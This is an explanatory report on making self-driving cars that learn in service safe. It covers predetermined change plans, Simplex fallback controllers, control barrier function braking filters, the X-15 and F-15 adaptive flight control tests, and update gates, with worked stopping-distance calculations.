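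Some devices do adapt within narrow limits, much as the fuel trim does in a car engine. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump adjusts its dosing to the user's recent insulin needs each time the user fits a new pod, roughly every three days.

### What makes driving different

A plan that is safe for ultrasound software may not be safe for a car, because the consequences of a bad update differ.

| | Aircraft | Ultrasound guidance | Self-driving car |
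|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a bad output in time? | The pilots, under EASA's current guidance | The user, or the doctor who reads the images | A supervising driver, often within a second or two; in a driverless taxi, usually only other software |
| How quickly does harm show? | At once in an accident; lesser faults may appear only in reports and recordings | Sometimes months later, if a poor image hides a disease | At once in a crash; near misses only if someone looks for them |
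| How many units share a fault? | Every aircraft with that version | Every scanner with that version | Every car with that version, sometimes thousands overnight |

The most important difference from cars is the time available to intervene. If Caption Guidance accepts a blurred image, a doctor can ask for another one. At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds that a driver might need to notice a mistake and react. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only systems whose users make decisions themselves or can override the system at any time. A driverless taxi would fall into the "advanced automation" category, which EASA began to address only in its 2026 draft.

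As EASA points out, having a human "in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the time or information to correct a mistake. In the Austin school-bus incident, Waymo's remote assistant was available but gave the car the wrong answer.

Harm from driving is easier for regulators to notice than harm from medical software, because a crash is usually obvious. If an ultrasound update made one image in 200 slightly misleading, patients might go untreated for months before anyone linked their cases to the software. A car developer can notice a rise in minor crashes within weeks and withdraw the release, though rare fatal faults take much longer to find.

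A central update spreads a fault through all three kinds of product, so the number of units matters less than it might seem. The products differ in how many people a fault can reach before someone intervenes. Tesla's faulty 2021 update could make any of more than 11,000 cars brake suddenly in traffic. A bad ultrasound release could also reach thousands of patients, but a trained person would normally look at each result before treating anyone.

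### Could a predetermined plan work for cars?

The strongest reason to adopt such plans is that they would commit a developer to its pass marks before it saw the results. Waymo has published the criteria for its releases but not the scores a release must reach. Under a plan, the authority would know the pass marks and could check whether the developer had kept to them. The developer could release a correction as soon as it passed, without waiting for a new approval. The EU's AI Act already contains a similar rule on changes assessed in advance, although the rule does not apply directly to type-approved cars.

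The update for stop signs with a reflective border would suit a plan well. The developer could describe a single change, adding labelled images of the new signs and retraining only the sign classifier. The protocol could require no errors on 3,000 separate images of stop signs, no new errors on red lights, and a test in complete cars. The impact assessment would have to identify what else in the car uses the classifier's output.

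The strongest reason against using such a plan for driving is that a change can cause harm far from the function the developer meant to improve, so the plan's tests may miss it. If a plan had covered the Waymo release behind the school-bus recall, its tests would probably have mainly measured the accuracy of the new predictions, which may well have improved. Some of the ContinualDrive planners would also have passed a badly chosen test while driving worse.

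Ultrasound guidance is easier to test than driving because specialists can look at an image and say whether it is good enough. A driving decision changes what other people do next, and there may be several acceptable decisions or none. Regulators could therefore reasonably allow plans for changing narrow parts of a car whose correct output people can check, such as a sign classifier. A change to the planner or to an end-to-end model should still get a full review of the whole car, because nobody can yet list the ways it might go wrong.

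Poisoning is another reason to keep the plans narrow, because a backdoored classifier could pass the agreed tests and be released to the whole fleet without outside examination. An authority could reduce this risk by requiring records of the training data and running its own secret sticker tests on each release, though this would slow releases somewhat.

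## Can learning in service be confined so that it stays safe?

A predetermined plan limits which new versions a developer may release. Engineers could instead let a car change its own software as it drives, and limit the harm those changes can do. A simpler program could take over when the car gets close to danger, or a filter could correct individual commands. Engineers could also let the car change only a few numbers, or require it to test each change before using it. Experience with such limits comes mostly from aviation, where adaptive controls flew on a rocket plane as early as 1961.

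### A simpler controller that takes over

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a design called Simplex, which pairs a learned controller with a much simpler one:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as accelerating.
2. A runtime monitor compares the car's speed, its surroundings and the uncertainty of its sensors with conditions that engineers set beforehand.
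3. If the conditions hold, the car carries out the action.
4. If they do not, a fallback controller takes over and, for example, brakes or continues at low speed.

The fallback drives less well than the learned controller, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the car safe within a defined range of conditions. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller behaves, so it still holds when that controller changes.

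The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent a collision. A car travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, needs 19.6 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car may travel another 5.6 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor must therefore switch at least 25.2 metres before an obstacle. In more complicated situations, the monitor can calculate every position the car could reach in the next few moments and switch if any of them is dangerous.

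Traffic does not always leave that much room. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, no fallback can stop the car in time, so the monitor would also have to limit the car's speed beside parked vans. Terrosi and colleagues found that a monitor can also become less effective as the controller learns. A Simplex design avoids that problem only in situations its proof covers. Zheng and colleagues offer a research agenda and do not measure how often the proof would cover situations on real roads.

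### A filter for each command

Switching takes all control away from the learned controller, whereas a filter changes only the commands that would lead to danger. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) lists one filtering method, the control barrier function, among the ways to guarantee that a learned controller stays within its specification.

Engineers first define a safety margin h, which is zero or more as long as the car is safe. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

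dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive constant. The car may use up a large margin quickly, but must use it up more slowly as it gets smaller. If the condition always holds, the margin after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

Suppose a car is approaching a stop line at distance d and speed v, and its brakes can reliably slow it at a rate b. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which leaves a margin of:

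h = d − v²/(2b)

If the car's acceleration is a, the margin changes at a rate of −v − va/b. Inserting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration the filter can allow:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The table uses a speed of 14 m/s, reliable braking of 5 m/s² and an α of 1 per second. In each case, the learned controller outputs a command to accelerate at 1 m/s².

| Distance to the stop line | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration | What the car does |
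|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 20.4 m | 2.3 m/s² | Accelerates at 1 m/s², as requested |
| 30 m | 10.4 m | −1.3 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 22 m | 2.4 m | −4.1 m/s² | Brakes hard |
| 19.6 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | Brakes at the full reliable rate |

This protection holds however much the learned controller changes, provided the other numbers are right. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², it needs 32.7 metres to stop. A car that began full braking at 19.6 metres would stop 13 metres past the line. The formula also assumes that the car responds instantly, so engineers need to add extra margin for delays.

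### Letting only a few numbers change

Bounded adaptation extends the idea of the fuel trim to other settings with tested ranges. Only a few settings can be included, because their effects can combine. Testing one setting at 11 values takes 11 tests, but testing every combination of six such settings takes about 1.8 million. At one minute per simulation, that would take one computer more than three years.

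A range that is safe in one set of conditions may also be dangerous in another. The X-15, an American rocket plane, had this problem because it flew both in dense air and above 350,000 feet, where its tail surfaces had almost no effect. One of the three aircraft had a control system that adjusted its own gains, which determine how far the control surfaces move to correct a given error in the aircraft's rotation. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. Each gain had a fixed minimum and maximum, so the adaptation was bounded.

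A simplified calculation shows why the right gain depends on the air. Suppose each correction changes the error like this:

new error = (1 − K × E) × old error

K is the gain and E is the effectiveness of the control surfaces. In thin air, with K = 5 and E = 0.1, each correction halves the error. If the aircraft descends into denser air and E rises to 0.5, each correction with the same gain multiplies the error by −1.5, so the aircraft swings from one side to the other, further each time.

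The real system was sometimes slow to lower its gain as the aircraft descended, because slack in the mechanical linkages delayed the oscillation that should have triggered the reduction. Electrical noise could have the opposite effect, and on one flight it reduced the gains so much that the pilot switched from automatic to manual thruster control. The system had adapted to a misleading signal, much as a learning car might adapt to a doctored sign.

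The system also steadied the aircraft earlier during its return to the atmosphere, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain systems for flights to the edge of space. In most other phases of flight, pilots rated the two kinds about equally.

### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the adaptive X-15 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the accident on that flight to an experiment in a wingtip pod. A minute after launch, the experiment's motor began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required environmental testing of the equipment before installation.

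Adams reported warning lights, but ground controllers kept telling him the flight looked good. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reports that the aircraft drifted off its heading and went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. It came out of the resulting spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

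The adaptive system did not start the accident, but Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillations it induced destroyed the aircraft. NASA's 1971 report also blames the X-15's use of the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, because demanding too much movement for one left none for the other. Adams was supposed to disengage the adaptive system when he switched to manual thruster control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations. But his workload was extremely high, and the evidence suggests that he forgot.

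*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only accident in aerospace flight to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. This is weak evidence about the risk without a count of how many such vehicles have flown. NASA still chose adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket, borrowing concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

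### Neural networks that adapted in an F-15

In 2006, NASA tested neural networks that adjusted the controls of a heavily modified F-15 in flight. To simulate damage, engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable surfaces of the horizontal tail. A command to pitch up or down then had half its normal effect and also made the aircraft roll. The networks received no information about the failure. They adjusted their weights 80 times a second to reduce the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual responses to the pilot.

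NASA limited the adaptation in several ways. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* reports that the networks ran on a separate processor, while the main control laws ran on a system with four redundant channels. Each weight had a maximum size. The networks also ignored small errors, so they would not keep adjusting to minor disturbances.

In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe a further safeguard, the "floating limiter". The networks' correction could move freely within a small window that slowly followed it, so the correction could grow large over time but not suddenly. If the correction kept pressing against the edge of the window or crossed a fixed outer limit, the research system disengaged automatically, whereas Adams had to remember to do this himself.

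NASA also restricted the flights to conditions in which it predicted structural loads of no more than 70% of the design limit. Engineers had wanted an onboard program to monitor the loads, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. They later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough either. A monitor in a car would also be constrained by memory and accuracy.

Two pilots rated how precisely they could hold position beside another aircraft. On their scale, 1 is the best rating and 10 the worst, and both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report these ratings with the frozen stabilator:

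| Position of the frozen stabilator | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, with adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position for level flight | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

The adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, and in one test it cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. Pilot A said the aircraft then felt "more like the baseline airplane". But in two of pilot B's tests, the adaptation made the aircraft prone to rolling back and forth as it and the pilot reacted to each other.

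All the weights were within their limits when this happened. The trouble arose because one weight in the pitch network had grown large, while a weight in the roll network that could have offset it had stayed small. The roll network did not correct this because the errors, though large enough to bother the pilot, were below its threshold for learning. Lowering that threshold would have helped here, but might have made the system too sensitive elsewhere.

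The pilots were adapting too. Without help from the networks, Pilot A rated the frozen stabilator a 5 at first and a 3 on a later flight. Part of a learning system's apparent improvement may therefore come from the user, and testers have to separate the user's adaptation from the system's.

According to Bosworth, turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning, and the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The limits kept a flawed adaptation from endangering the aircraft, but they could not make it helpful. NASA later flew an improved adaptive controller that handled failed control surfaces better.

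### Testing a change before it takes effect

Nobody could have tested each of the F-15's changes separately at 80 a second. An update gate slows the process down by keeping each change out of use until it has passed a set of tests. Goodman and colleagues, who work for the US Navy, built a prototype as a step towards tracking aircraft on carrier decks by camera. Their classifier has two sets of weights, a reserved set that stays fixed and an active set that keeps learning. The active set replaces the reserved one only under three conditions:

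1. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
2. The old weights fail those standards, or perform worse than the new ones if the operator has chosen to maximise performance.
3. A human supervisor approves, unless the operator has switched this requirement off.

A car with a gate like this would keep its old model whenever a new one failed. It would also need to save the previous model after each accepted change, so that it could switch back if trouble appeared later.

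The tests include stored images to detect forgetting. The system cannot measure its accuracy on new images, because they have no labels, so it relies on indirect measures such as the model's confidence and how closely an image resembles the training data. If the car has learned to misread a doctored road sign with confidence, the error could pass these checks, and the stored images would not reveal it because they would not include that sign.

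The researchers tested the prototype on small pictures of handwritten digits, rotated to imitate changing conditions. A classifier trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees got every image right at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining in service made no significant difference in one set of trials, where the angle changed quickly. In another set, which the researchers describe as slow change, it kept the classifier accurate well beyond its original range. For systems that did not retrain, or replaced their old data slowly, the monitor correctly raised an alarm when performance fell.

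It is hard to tell from these trials how fast a change is too fast. The "quick" trials turned the digits by 10 degrees at each step and the "slow" ones by 5 to 20 degrees, so the speeds overlap, and the researchers ran each set only three times. Rotated digits are also an awkward test for a system that labels its own data, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. The design includes a component to certify that the system will keep meeting its requirements for some time to come, but Goodman and colleagues left evaluating it to later work.

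Zheng and colleagues propose a way to reduce the work of recertification. Engineers write a contract for each component, stating the conditions it needs and what its output must satisfy. If an updated component still fulfils its contract, they may not need to verify the whole car again. This works well for requirements that engineers can check directly, such as "answer within 50 milliseconds". A requirement such as "label every stop sign correctly" is just as easy to write, but engineers can only test it on samples.

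### Obeying every limit and missing the stop sign

The braking filter relies on the position of the stop line, which it gets from the part of the car that reads signs. Suppose a car has learned to read a certain stop sign as a 50 km/h limit. It approaches a junction at that speed, and its sensors show 200 metres of clear road. With no stop line in the calculation, the margin is 180 metres, and the filter would permit far more acceleration than the car could produce.

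A crossing car then appears from behind a building when the first car is 12 metres from the crossing car's path. The filter immediately triggers full braking, but the first car needs 19.6 metres to stop, so it reaches the other car's path at 31 km/h. The first car had satisfied every braking constraint until the other car appeared.

A runtime monitor that used the same sign reading would fail in the same way. Checking the format of the classifier's output would not help either, since "50 km/h limit" is a valid answer. Zheng and colleagues warn that this kind of error can pass between components in the correct form and still make all the later reasoning wrong. They suggest that components report their uncertainty, but a car that has learned the wrong answer may report very little.

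The Waymo taxis that passed stopped school buses show a similar gap. The citations involved no collisions, so a filter that only kept the cars a safe distance from people and vehicles might never have intervened.

### What maps and other sensors would add

A stop line stored in a map would give the filter the distance it lacks. The car could then stop if either the map or the camera indicated a stop sign. Suppose the classifier missed one stop sign in 1,000 and the map lacked one in 200. If those errors were unrelated, both would fail at only one sign in 200,000.

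But the errors would be related if the developer built the map from the same classifier's readings. A poisoned model could then misread the sign and also leave the stop line off the map. A separately trained model or a human surveyor would give better protection, and a car should not be able to delete a stop line from the map by itself. Even a map that was accurate when it was made would not show a stop sign that went up yesterday. An outdated map could also make the car stop for a sign that no longer exists and risk being hit from behind.

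A laser scanner can detect a crossing vehicle without recognising what kind it is, though not through a building. At short range it may also detect the octagonal outline of a stop sign, which a false colour or sticker would not change. A cheaper addition is a frozen copy of the released classifier, running beside the one that learns. If the frozen copy detects a stop sign and the learning one does not, the car should stop. This would catch many faults learned on the road, but not a backdoor already in the release.

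### Which functions could learn

These designs would suit functions where engineers can state the limits in numbers and the car can check them without relying on what it has learned.

| Function | Could it learn in the car? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance or parking preference | Yes | Stays within tested settings, with all safety checks active |
| Smoothness of braking | Yes | A fixed filter can override it |
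| Estimate of braking strength | Mostly downwards | Never assumes stronger brakes than the tested value |
| Camera alignment | Within a small range | A separate sensor confirms it; larger errors need a workshop |
| Adjustment to fog or image noise | Perhaps, after more testing | Brief, limited to a few parameters, then reset |
| Meaning of signs, detection of pedestrians | No | The car has no reliable way to check the new answers |
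| Right of way and choice of path | No | A collision filter cannot judge whether the decision was right |

Even learning in the cautious direction needs a limit. If a faulty sensor lowered the car's estimate of its braking to 2 m/s², the car would calculate a stopping distance of 49 metres from 50 km/h instead of 19.6. It would brake far too early for every junction, which could confuse the drivers behind it. If a brake test at low speed contradicts the estimate, the car should restore the tested value. Otherwise, it should signal that it needs a repair.
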